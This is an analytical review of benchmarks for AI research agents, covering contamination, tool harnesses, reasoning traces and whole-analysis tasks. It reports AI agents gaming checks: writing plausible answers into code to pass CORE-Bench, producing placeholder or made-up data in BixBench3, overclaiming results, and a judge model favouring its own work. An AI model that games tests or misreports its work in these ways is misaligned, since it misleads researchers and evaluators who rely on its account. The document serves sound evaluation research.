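Scores on LABBench2 rose quickly. The best model on Edison's leaderboard in March scored 60.9%. In the results table that Google published with Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, that model scored 86.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.2% (Zeeb, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). Edison hasn't added either model to its leaderboard.

The new scores overturn the paper's general conclusion that current models have a long way to go on these tasks. They are less informative about particular families, because Zeeb reports only one number per model. But if Gemini 3.8 Flash's 86.2% is an equal average of the benchmark's 15 parts, its shortfalls from a perfect score add up to 15 × 13.8, or 207 points. In March the best models' shortfalls on databases, supplements, sequences, cloning and figures in papers the model has to find added up to 295 points,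 so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have beaten the March record on at least one of these five. Databases and supplements account for only 118 of the 295 points, so the new average doesn't show that models have improved on either.

Even this conclusion depends on how Google ran the test. According to the *LABBench2* page in the Inspect Evals library, evaluators can choose which families to run and whether to run them with no tools, with the developer's own search tools, or with an agent in an isolated computing environment. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the model's improvements to extra reasoning steps and repeated tool calls, which should help with searching.

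Contamination could also have contributed. Google DeepMind's technical summary, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives the model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, though its knowledge of some subjects may stop in January 2025. Edison had put the LABBench2 questions online in February, so the training data could have included them, but the dates don't show that it did.

A model that is good at finding and reading evidence may still make bad decisions about what to do with it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LABBench2, tests whether models can choose the next experiment from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4% of the criteria, which were based on what each laboratory had decided, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scores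 are rough because there are only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's actual choice isn't always the best one available. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86% on LABBench2 and only 18% on *LabBench*, which is a reason not to treat a LABBench2 score as a measure of research ability in general.

### Answers on the web

A model that can search the web for evidence may also find the test questions there. LABBench2 is on Hugging Face, a public site for datasets, and copies of other benchmarks are on exam-preparation sites and forums. Researchers call this problem search-time contamination.

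Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on six sets of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect, and looked for three kinds of leak:

- The search results contain web addresses associated with the benchmark.
- A page contains the question or its source passage, without the answer.
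- A page contains both the question and its answer.

Only the last kind of page clearly helped. The agent found one for about 1% of questions on MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, and 24% on MedMCQA, an older one that many sites have copied. By the paper's figures, it answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly and 85% of the rest, for an overall score of 87.3%. Web search had raised that score by 15 points, so if the leaked questions were otherwise about as hard as the rest, leaks explain only a small part of that gain.

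Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 questions taken from Humanity's Last Exam, and it probably overstates the effect of leaked answers on this set. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions for which its search results had no suspicious web addresses. But it found a page with the answer for only three questions, and without those three its score would be 23.3%, a reduction of 1.5 points. The automatic detector may have missed a few leaks, since on another benchmark it caught 83% of those that people found.

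Commercial agents can encounter many more leaks. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. The more serious problem is that these questions don't test the search ability of a model that can score 97% from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents in general search or only verify what they already know. Running the same questions with search turned off is a simple way to check whether they require it. Models score much higher on LABBench2 with tools, which suggests that many of its questions do require looking something up.

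Whether a page counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the test. Valyu Deep Research appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, rather than the open web. It had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that index. Finding the original paper is a shortcut in a test of reasoning, but it is the task in LitQA3, where the leak to prevent is a copy of the benchmark.

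### Fixed collections of documents

The web also changes between runs. A page may disappear, a search company may change how it ranks results, or someone may post the answers. Two models tested a month apart therefore take slightly different tests, and nobody can repeat either test exactly.

To avoid this, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult fact-finding questions on general subjects. OpenAI's o3 model received each question and its answer, and searched for pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and looking for missing evidence, which left 830 questions. The team added pages that looked relevant but didn't support the answer, so that the right ones would still be hard to find.

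Because the collection was fixed, Chen and colleagues could change only the search method. They compared BM25, which matches words, with a neural method that compares meanings. They also gave two models all the documents needed for each answer, which removed the search step.

| Model | Word matching (%) | Meaning-based search (%) | Evidence supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |
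| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1 could answer almost every question when it was given the evidence, so nearly all its failures came from the search. The same was true of Qwen3-32B, which averaged fewer than one search per question despite being instructed to use the search tool. GPT-5 averaged more than 20. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, the two models tested with the evidence supplied, scored 25 points apart when they used the better search method and only 10 points apart when they didn't have to search.

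The search method also affected the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with word matching but lost to both with meaning-based search. A company that tests models with one search engine but deploys them with another could therefore choose the wrong model.

These are older models, but researchers still use the collection. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) has agents search the documents with terminal commands instead of a search engine, an experiment that would be impossible on the live web.

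Fixing the collection makes the test somewhat artificial, because every question has its evidence somewhere among the documents, and a scientist can't assume that about the literature. The team dropped questions for which neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence, and these may have been the hardest to research. Results also depend on the collection's size, and enlarging it to 9.8 million documents lowered Qwen3-32B's score with meaning-based search from 10.4% to 7.1%. Finding new work is one reason to test retrieval, but a fixed collection can't show whether a model would find a paper published last week.

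### Keeping the test away from the model

Blocking known copies of a benchmark is an easier remedy and leaves the rest of the web available. An evaluator can exclude the site that hosts the dataset and any page whose address contains the benchmark's name. But copies turn up on forums, question banks and teaching sites too. Wang and colleagues warn that checking addresses alone will miss some of these, and they recommend recording every search and page visit so that auditors can look for leaks afterwards. Commercial agents often provide only a summary and a list of links, which makes this difficult.

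Benchmark makers can also restrict access to the questions. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who downloads a dataset to register, banning reposting, and using private or newly generated questions. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial that goes further by testing one of its smaller Gemini models on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographically protected environment. Its partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The aim is to keep anyone from using the questions to prepare later models for the test.

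Questions that require web search are harder to protect in this way because the agent has to send parts of the question to a search engine, whose operator can store them. A confidential test of retrieval would need its own search engine and documents inside the protected environment, so it would have the same drawbacks as a fixed collection.

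## Tools, harnesses and the reasoning behind a result

Scientists use search engines, run simulations, fit models to data and operate instruments. A tool-augmented evaluation gives an AI model similar tools. The model then works as an agent, and its score depends partly on the software and budget it is given.

### How an agent works with tools

Suppose an agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool, such as those for adding a reagent, filtering or performing a flame test. The model outputs a request for one action, such as adding hydrochloric acid. The harness passes the request to the tool, which in a simulated laboratory is a program that calculates the reaction. The tool returns an observation, such as that a white solid has formed, which suggests the solution contains silver, lead or one form of mercury. Ammonia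 dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride, so a sensible next step is to filter off the solid and add ammonia to it. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

If *h*ₜ is the conversation at step *t*, *a*ₜ the model's action and *o*ₜ the observation that follows, the next conversation is

*h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

The model chooses each action from this growing record, so it can correct itself when an observation contradicts an earlier guess. But a wrong guess also stays in the record and can cause errors in every later step.

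The main argument for testing models with tools is that much research, such as molecular simulation, is impossible without them. A test without tools can also rank models wrongly for people who will use them with tools. In LABBench2, GPT-5.2 rose from fourth of five models to first when the models were given tools.

The drawback is that the score no longer describes the model alone. The budget can change it, and so can the way the harness handles a badly worded request. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If a harness runs it five times, independently, and takes the majority answer, it will be right 68% of the time at five times the cost. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the 68% came from a better model.

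### AstaBench: common tools and a price for every score

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, built a suite of 11 benchmarks to try to separate these influences. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) sorts the suite's problems into four categories.

| Category | Benchmarks | Test problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature understanding | 5 | 617 | Find the papers that match a difficult query |
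| Code and execution | 3 | 982 | Rerun a published experiment from its code |
| Data analysis | 1 | 239 | Find and verify a hypothesis in a dataset |
| End-to-end discovery | 2 | 80 | Turn a research idea into working code and a written report |

Ai2 supplies two standard tools. One searches a collection of scientific papers and returns only those published before a cut-off date, so every agent searches the same literature and none can find the answers in later papers. The other is a notebook that runs Python code. Developers may substitute their own tools, but the leaderboard labels agents that use them. The leaderboard also lists the average cost per problem, calculated from a fixed price list so that a later price cut doesn't make newer agents look more efficient.

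A model with a low price per word can still be expensive to use. In the 2025 tests, two cheap models took so many extra steps, or got stuck in loops so often, that they cost about twice as much per problem as expensive models and scored lower.

The harness made a clear difference in 2025. Ai2's agent Asta v0, which passes each task to a specialised sub-agent, scored 53.0%. The next best agent, GPT-5 running in ReAct, scored 44.0%. ReAct is a simple general harness in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool requests. Switching to the newer GPT-5 improved ReAct's results but lowered those of several specialised agents. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's.

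Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), published in April, gives results for newer models, all run in ReAct.

| Agent | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5 |
| Asta v0 (from 2025, specialised harness) | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5 |

Within a year, better models in a general harness had overtaken older models in a specialised harness built around them. The ranking depends on the budget, though, because Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.54 per problem and GPT-5.5 cost $1.61. A laboratory with a fixed budget could run GPT-5.5 on more than twice as many problems.

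GPT-5.5 did best on code and data analysis and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.7 on literature. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on end-to-end discovery, but a Claude model also judged that category. K-Bench showed how much a judge's preference for its own model family can matter, so another judge needs to confirm this lead. Ai2 had also replaced the previous judge with one stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, and had rescored the older agents.

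A partial score can greatly overstate an agent's ability to complete an end-to-end task. In 2025 the best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps in the harder version of these tasks, but it finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% chance of success on each of ten steps would complete all ten about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The tasks are all in computer science, where an agent can run experiments as software.

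### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

AstaBench mostly compares whole agents. To show what a harness contributes, researchers have to run the same model in different harnesses on the same tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this for part of its 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Three of the benchmarks involve scientific work, such as reproducing the results of published papers.

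On CORE-Bench Hard, the paper-reproduction benchmark, a specialised harness beat a general one in nine of 12 comparisons. On a set of programming tasks, the specialised harness won 11 of 12. If the two harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win nine or more by luck about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. The evidence that specialised harnesses do better is therefore stronger for programming than for science. On web tasks, the better harness depended on the model, with Claude models doing better in one and OpenAI's models in another.

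More computation did not reliably raise scores. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy. One web agent cost $1,577 and another $171, although their accuracy was within two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to show the effect of the harness, but the two agents also ran different models.

A later audit found errors in the leaderboard itself. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) of Shandong University re-examined a comparison on airline customer-service tasks in which the general harness trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The benchmark graded only conversations that ended in a particular way, and the software recorded the rest as failures. In the specialised harness, 98% of conversations ended that way, compared with 51% in the general harness. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations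 by the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

This fault comes from how the airline benchmark ends a conversation, so it doesn't by itself undermine the comparisons on programming or paper reproduction. A more widespread fault inflated the reported costs, because the leaderboard counted some model calls twice. Of the 134 runs that Liu checked, recorded usage was exactly doubled in 70 and unaffected in 46. If only the more expensive of the two web agents was double-counted, the ninefold difference in cost would shrink to less than fivefold. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings, but as of November they hadn't corrected the numbers.

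The data have since grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing, so even these data can only partly separate the effect of a model from that of its harness.

### Corral: is it the model or the harness?

The ion-identification task described above comes from Corral, a set of scientific environments built to make that separation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses across eight domains, with more than 25,000 runs. In four domains, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, or operating a real atomic force microscope. A fifth domain, planning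 a chemical synthesis, calls for strategy. In the other three, the agent has to form and test hypotheses to identify ions, work out a molecule's structure from spectra, or infer a hidden electrical circuit.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The two harnesses were ReAct and structured tool calling, in which the model puts each tool request in a fixed format, separate from its reasoning. The table gives average scores on complete tasks, and the last row averages all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level.

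| Task | Claude, ReAct (%) | Claude, tool calling (%) | GPT-4o, ReAct (%) | GPT-4o, tool calling (%) | GPT-OSS, ReAct (%) | GPT-OSS, tool calling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a catalyst surface | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Plan a synthesis (easiest level) | 85 | 88 | 75 | 85 | 5 | 78 |
| Infer a circuit | 73 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 47 |
| Find a structure from spectra (harder level) | 39 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
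| Identify ions (hardest level) | 28 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all 17 | 53 | 49 | 22 | 20 | 4 | 32 |

To explain the differences, the team gave the models short questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. From the answers they estimated each model's ability with an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then predicted success on the tasks with an equation that can be simplified to

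log-odds of success = *c* + *kK* + *rR* + *g* + other effects,

where *K* is the model's estimated knowledge, *R* is its reasoning ability and *g* is the effect of the harness. The numbers *c*, *k* and *r* differ between domains and difficulty levels. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the equation explained, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the harness for only 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix these agents. Bisht and colleagues repeat the figures in support of the same view, but two of them also worked on Corral, so theirs isn't an independent confirmation.

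The estimated harness effect is small overall, but the harness made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B. That model averaged 4% in ReAct and 32% with tool calling, which moved it from far behind GPT-4o to well ahead. Claude and GPT-4o did slightly worse with tool calling. The equation has a single harness effect for all three models, so these opposite changes partly cancel out. None of the eight versions of the equation that the team compared let the harness effect vary by model. Formatting errors may explain the large effect on GPT-OSS-120B, since 41% of its runs contained badly formed output, which the team deliberately didn't repair. A harness that asked the model to fix its formatting might have rescued many of those runs.

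Shares of variance also depend on what the researchers choose to compare. If three models score 20 points below average, at the average and 20 points above it, and two harnesses differ by four points, the choice of harness accounts for 1.5% of the combined variance. If the harnesses differed by 20 points, the harness's share would be 27%. Corral's two harnesses were nearly identical apart from the format of requests. The study left out separate planners, long-term memory and teams of agents, and it allowed only 20 to 40 model calls per task.

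More elaborate harnesses can change an agent's behaviour. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code on a research task about choosing training data. A harness that listed possible strategies raised the share of attempts that tried a new kind of approach from 27% to 43%, but it didn't improve the best result. Making the agent adapt methods from published papers raised the best score from 34.0 to 34.9. This modest gain gives some support to the Corral team's view.

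### What the short questions predicted

Corral's short questions resemble an exam, but the 41.4% is limited evidence that exams predict performance on research tasks. Higher estimated reasoning ability went with more success at every combination of domain and difficulty. However, each combination had its own values of *c*, *k* and *r*, and there were only three models. Three adjustable numbers can fit three models' results very closely even when the questions would predict little about a fourth. The team's statistical assumptions discouraged extreme values, but its cross-validation held out individual results rather than a whole model, so it didn't test how well the questions predict a new model's performance.

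Judging by their raw scores, the models seem much better at interpreting observations than at planning experiments and keeping track of the results. All three scored 95% on the reasoning questions about molecular simulation, but their scores on the easier simulation tasks ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the model and harness. In ion identification, GPT-OSS-120B scored 60% on both the knowledge and the reasoning questions, close to Claude's 70%, but at the easiest level it solved 16% of the tasks, while Claude solved more than half.

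### How the agents treated evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, did and observed. They used only ReAct traces because these include written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. On a second pass, it drew links between the steps, for example from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis.

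Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. In 26% of traces, they revised a belief after evidence refuted it. In one trace, Claude proposed a molecule whose simulated spectrum showed six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote that its proposal therefore couldn't be correct, but then blamed the simulation and submitted the same molecule as its answer.

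Such cases are hard to defend, but the percentages can mislead because longer traces give an agent more chances to ignore evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% counts any trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. If an agent overlooked 5% of its observations at random, it would ignore something in 23% of traces with five observations and 64% of traces with 20. Claude, which was the most successful model and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

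The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no revision. It doesn't mean that agents rejected refuting evidence 74% of the time. The rate was 41% for Claude, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, so it rose with the stronger model. (One passage in the paper's appendix instead gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which contradicts the table it cites.)

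The labelling rules probably inflated the count of ignored evidence. They required every tool message to count as evidence, even routine output that called for no response. This may be why agents "ignored" evidence most often in the procedural domains, at 82%, and least often in the hypothesis-driven ones, at 60%. The rules also required the labelling model to leave out any uncertain link, and a missing link makes evidence look unused.

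Human checks only partly establish whether the model's labels are reliable. On a sample of 25 traces, three experts agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. But they were reviewing labels the model had already assigned, which is easier than labelling a trace from scratch, and they marked almost all of them correct. Cohen's kappa between the experts was therefore only 0.067, close to chance. The paper gives more weight to an adjusted kappa of 0.853, but with two possible verdicts that statistic is just twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no new information.

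A separate experiment gives better evidence of a weakness in hypothesis-driven work, because it doesn't rely on these labels. The team started new runs with part of an earlier successful run already in the conversation. In the procedural domains, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In synthesis planning, ion identification and structure determination, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. In the last two domains, including late steps from a failed run lowered success to 12% or less. The agents evidently had trouble abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning.

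All these results describe older models, so Corral's figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for today's best agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, and on AstaBench the best ReAct score rose from 44.0% to 58.0% between the 2025 paper and the April 2026 update. Corral also hasn't been used to test the strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Science News reports that no agents built on reasoning models have been tested on it, but that isn't entirely right, since the Corral paper attributes GPT-OSS-120B's long outputs to this kind of reasoning.

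### Reliability over repeated trials

An agent's average score doesn't show whether someone can depend on the agent. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, often called pass@k. The chance that every trial succeeds is *p*ᵏ, or pass^k. The same agent can score high on pass@k and low on pass^k.

| Success rate per trial | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
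|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | more than 99.99% | 77% |

If a model succeeds on 50% of independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer could correctly report the first figure, and a critic the second. The first is relevant to a chemist who can test five suggestions and keep the one that works, while the second matters more to someone who runs an analysis automatically every night and doesn't check the output.

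Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and the tasks equally hard. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others also averages 50%, but both measures stay at 50% however many times the tasks are repeated. Its user could learn which tasks to trust it with, so it is easier to use safely than an agent with the same average that succeeds at random on every task.

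In Corral's repeated-trial experiments, the chance that every trial succeeded fell below 5% within four to six trials for ion identification and structure determination. This is partly because the team selected tasks that agents had solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which excluded the ones they solved consistently.

### When checking the result is enough

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the way an agent works can't justify its conclusions if it ignores evidence. One reply is that a correct result can be checked however it was produced. If a proof checker accepts a proof, for example, nobody needs to know how the agent found it. *EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can discover new scientific insights, notes that recent agents have solved longstanding scientific problems and search especially well when the goal is explicit and the outcome can be verified. On such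 problems, poor reasoning mainly wastes computing time.

The reply weakens as checking gets slower. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, a user will need to check 20 attempts on average to find a correct one. With a proof checker, that might take minutes. Bisht and colleagues point out that in materials research a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of stability, while an attempt to make the material can take months. When tests take this long, researchers need agents that discard bad ideas before anyone tests them, which is the skill Corral found lacking.

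A check can also be too narrow. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had passed the tests on CORE-Bench and another scientific benchmark by writing plausible answers directly into their code. A result reached without cheating may also fail outside the conditions of the test. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", had coding agents try to rediscover a known method for identifying particles in a physics simulation. In four of 20 runs with the main model and four of eight runs with two other models, the agents used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked right but failed when conditions changed. With so few runs, the true rate for the main model could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

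The paper proposes separate scores for the result, the explanation and the agent's honesty about its limits. Honesty needs its own score because a reader may rely on an agent's account of work they can't repeat, and K-Bench's judges reported overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments. In a simulation, an evaluator can test the explanation without judging the agent's reasoning, by changing the conditions and checking whether the agent's claim still holds.

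## Completing whole analyses from data and published studies

One task in BixBench3, a benchmark that Edison Scientific released in August 2026, is about how a small worm changes when it loses a gene called *TCER-1*. An agent receives raw sequencing data for two types of RNA. It must analyse each type separately, then combine the results to find changes that occur together. This takes a long series of steps, most of which use the output of an earlier one.

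Whole analyses like this pose difficulties that exam questions don't. The data can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Research software often fails to install, or depends on old versions of other programs. The agent also has to judge when the work is finished, and it can stop too early or spend hours on a repair that will never work.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an analysis has *n* steps, and an agent has a probability *e* of making a mistake on each one, independently of the others. If it notices and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes, the chance that the finished analysis contains none is

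[1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for an agent that makes a mistake on 2% of steps.

| Steps | No mistakes fixed | Half fixed | 80% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 45% |

An agent that gets 98% of steps right will complete a 50-step analysis without error only about a third of the time. If it fixes 80% of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.4%, and it can complete analyses about five times as long with the same chance of success. An exam question gives a model far less opportunity to show that it can fix its mistakes.

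Some mistakes are much harder to notice than a crash, which leaves an error message. An analysis that uses the wrong version of a genome, for example, may run to the end and produce a plausible table.

### BixBench3: from raw data to published tables

The original BixBench gave agents short data-analysis tasks in biology. FutureHouse presented it as a response to benchmarks that tested only specific, constrained tasks. It has since become fairly easy, and LLM Stats' *BixBench* page lists a score of 80.5% for GPT-5.5. On BixBench3, which requires whole analyses, the same model scored 43.1%.

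The 20 tasks in *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) come from published studies. The agent receives the research objective, the raw data, and instructions that name the tools, settings and filters to use. It has 24 hours on a computer with 128 GB of memory. The datasets range from 7 to 241 GB, so the largest won't fit in memory. The agent may request web pages, but a separate model blocks any that could reveal the answers, such as the original paper.

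Each task requires between four and 14 output files, such as a table of gene activity, for a total of 138. A program compares each file with the one that the study's authors published. For a typical table,

score = F1 for rows × F1 for columns × concordance.

F1 measures how well two lists match, and falls if entries are missing or extra. Concordance measures how closely the numbers agree and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the agent's numbers are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale. A file passes if its score is at least 0.8. Because the program multiplies the three parts of the score, a table that scored 0.92 on each would fail with 0.78.

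Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 files that agents had produced. They set the pass mark at 0.80, the average score of the files that kept the main biological meaning of the originals. Unless these files all had the same score, some of them scored below 0.80, so the pass mark probably fails some good work.

A model's overall score is the share of files that passed in each task, averaged over the 20 tasks. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol led 13 models with 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.47. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it formatted some files incorrectly in three tasks. The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) page now covers 20 models, with Gemini 4 Argon first at 0.523 and GPT-6 Astra fourth at 0.492. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to less than one extra task out of 20.

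The results only partly fit the idea that errors compound. The company's summary, Koch's *BixBench3* (2026), describes performance as generally declining along the chain of analysis, from 0.30 for files made directly from the raw data to 0.24 for those three or more stages away. The paper also reports 0.44 for files two stages away, the highest of the three scores. If every error carried forward, second-stage files could hardly score higher than the first-stage files they depend on. Perhaps small differences in a table of counts often leave the list of affected genes almost unchanged. The stages also involve different kinds of files, and some may be harder to match than others.

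Data size made a clearer difference. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. The larger tasks could also be harder in other ways, and with only 20 tasks it's difficult to tell whether size caused the drop.

To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each run with problems from a fixed list. Quitting early and getting stuck repeating a failed action were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. Made-up or placeholder data were also more common in low-scoring runs. In the 65 runs in the top quarter, the model quit early only once and never got stuck repeating a failed action.

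Across models, the number of problems had a correlation of −0.92 with the score. This overstates how well the labels explain the failures, because GPT-5.5 had access to each run's grades while labelling it and may have searched more thoroughly for problems in failed runs.

BixBench3 tests whether an agent can carry out a plan, since the instructions already specify the methods. GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 genomics problems from OpenAI, gives much less guidance. Koch and colleagues say its problems require three to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because BixBench3 gives credit for each file and GeneBench-Pro checks a final estimate.

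### SciWorkBench: judging what the data support

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the choice of method to the agent. The team, mostly from Alibaba, collected 647 candidate tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and kept 98. The data come from peer-reviewed papers or experts' private projects. Agents work offline with the necessary software already installed, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can get it to run.

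GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, marked the work against rubrics that experts had written. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also had the highest mean score of the 13 combinations of model and harness, at 57.38 out of 100. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 57.31. The marker wasn't told which model had done the work, but K-Bench's judges weren't either, and GPT-5.6 Sol still favoured its own work there. The same bias could explain its 0.07-point lead here.

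Four models ran in both harnesses.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |
| Average | 37.2 | 37.1 | −0.1 |

The choice of harness changed two models' scores by 14 points or more, but the average difference is almost zero because opposite effects on different models cancel out, as in Corral.

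Zhang and colleagues identify three recurring weaknesses, though they don't report how often each occurred:

- Agents often know the relevant science but apply a method that doesn't suit the structure of the data.
- They have trouble combining evidence from text, numbers, plots and images, so a misread image can distort a later calculation.
- They check whether the code ran and the files exist, but rarely whether the result makes scientific sense.

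Failing to check the science is especially harmful in a long analysis. In the formula above, an agent that doesn't check it has a high *c* for crashes but a low *c* for scientific mistakes, which produce no error message.

The rubric for the published example rewards routine data checks as well as scientific judgement. The agent must decide which of five explanations best accounts for the stability of ruthenium oxide catalysts, but 20 of the 100 points are for auditing the data, including five for verifying that 117 files are intact and five for reporting exact counts of numerical cells. An agent could earn or lose those ten points regardless of how well it reasons about the catalysts. Zhang and colleagues haven't released the full benchmark, so outsiders can't check whether the other rubrics are similar.

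### Terminal-Bench-Science: tasks from researchers' own work

For Terminal-Bench-Science, researchers adapted tasks from their own projects and wrote programs to test the results. One task is to use satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. Another is to prove a mathematical inequality in a form that a proof checker accepts. Terminal-Bench, a project that tests agents on command-line work, announced in August that 70 of 920 proposals became tasks in the first release.

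Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 did best at launch, passing 30.0% of its runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. These scores were low partly because the reviewers sought tasks that were hard for the newest models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, and used these two models to judge the difficulty. Choosing tasks that models fail can also let in broken tasks, so the reviewers confirmed that each one had a working solution.

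The record more than doubled within weeks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. To average 68.1%, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least that share of the tasks at least once, so most of them are solvable.

The page gives GPT-6 Astra's margin of error as 3.2 points, which matches the standard error for 210 independent runs. But the 210 runs are three attempts at each of 70 tasks, and a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If all three attempts at a task always had the same result, the standard error would be 5.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore uncertain.

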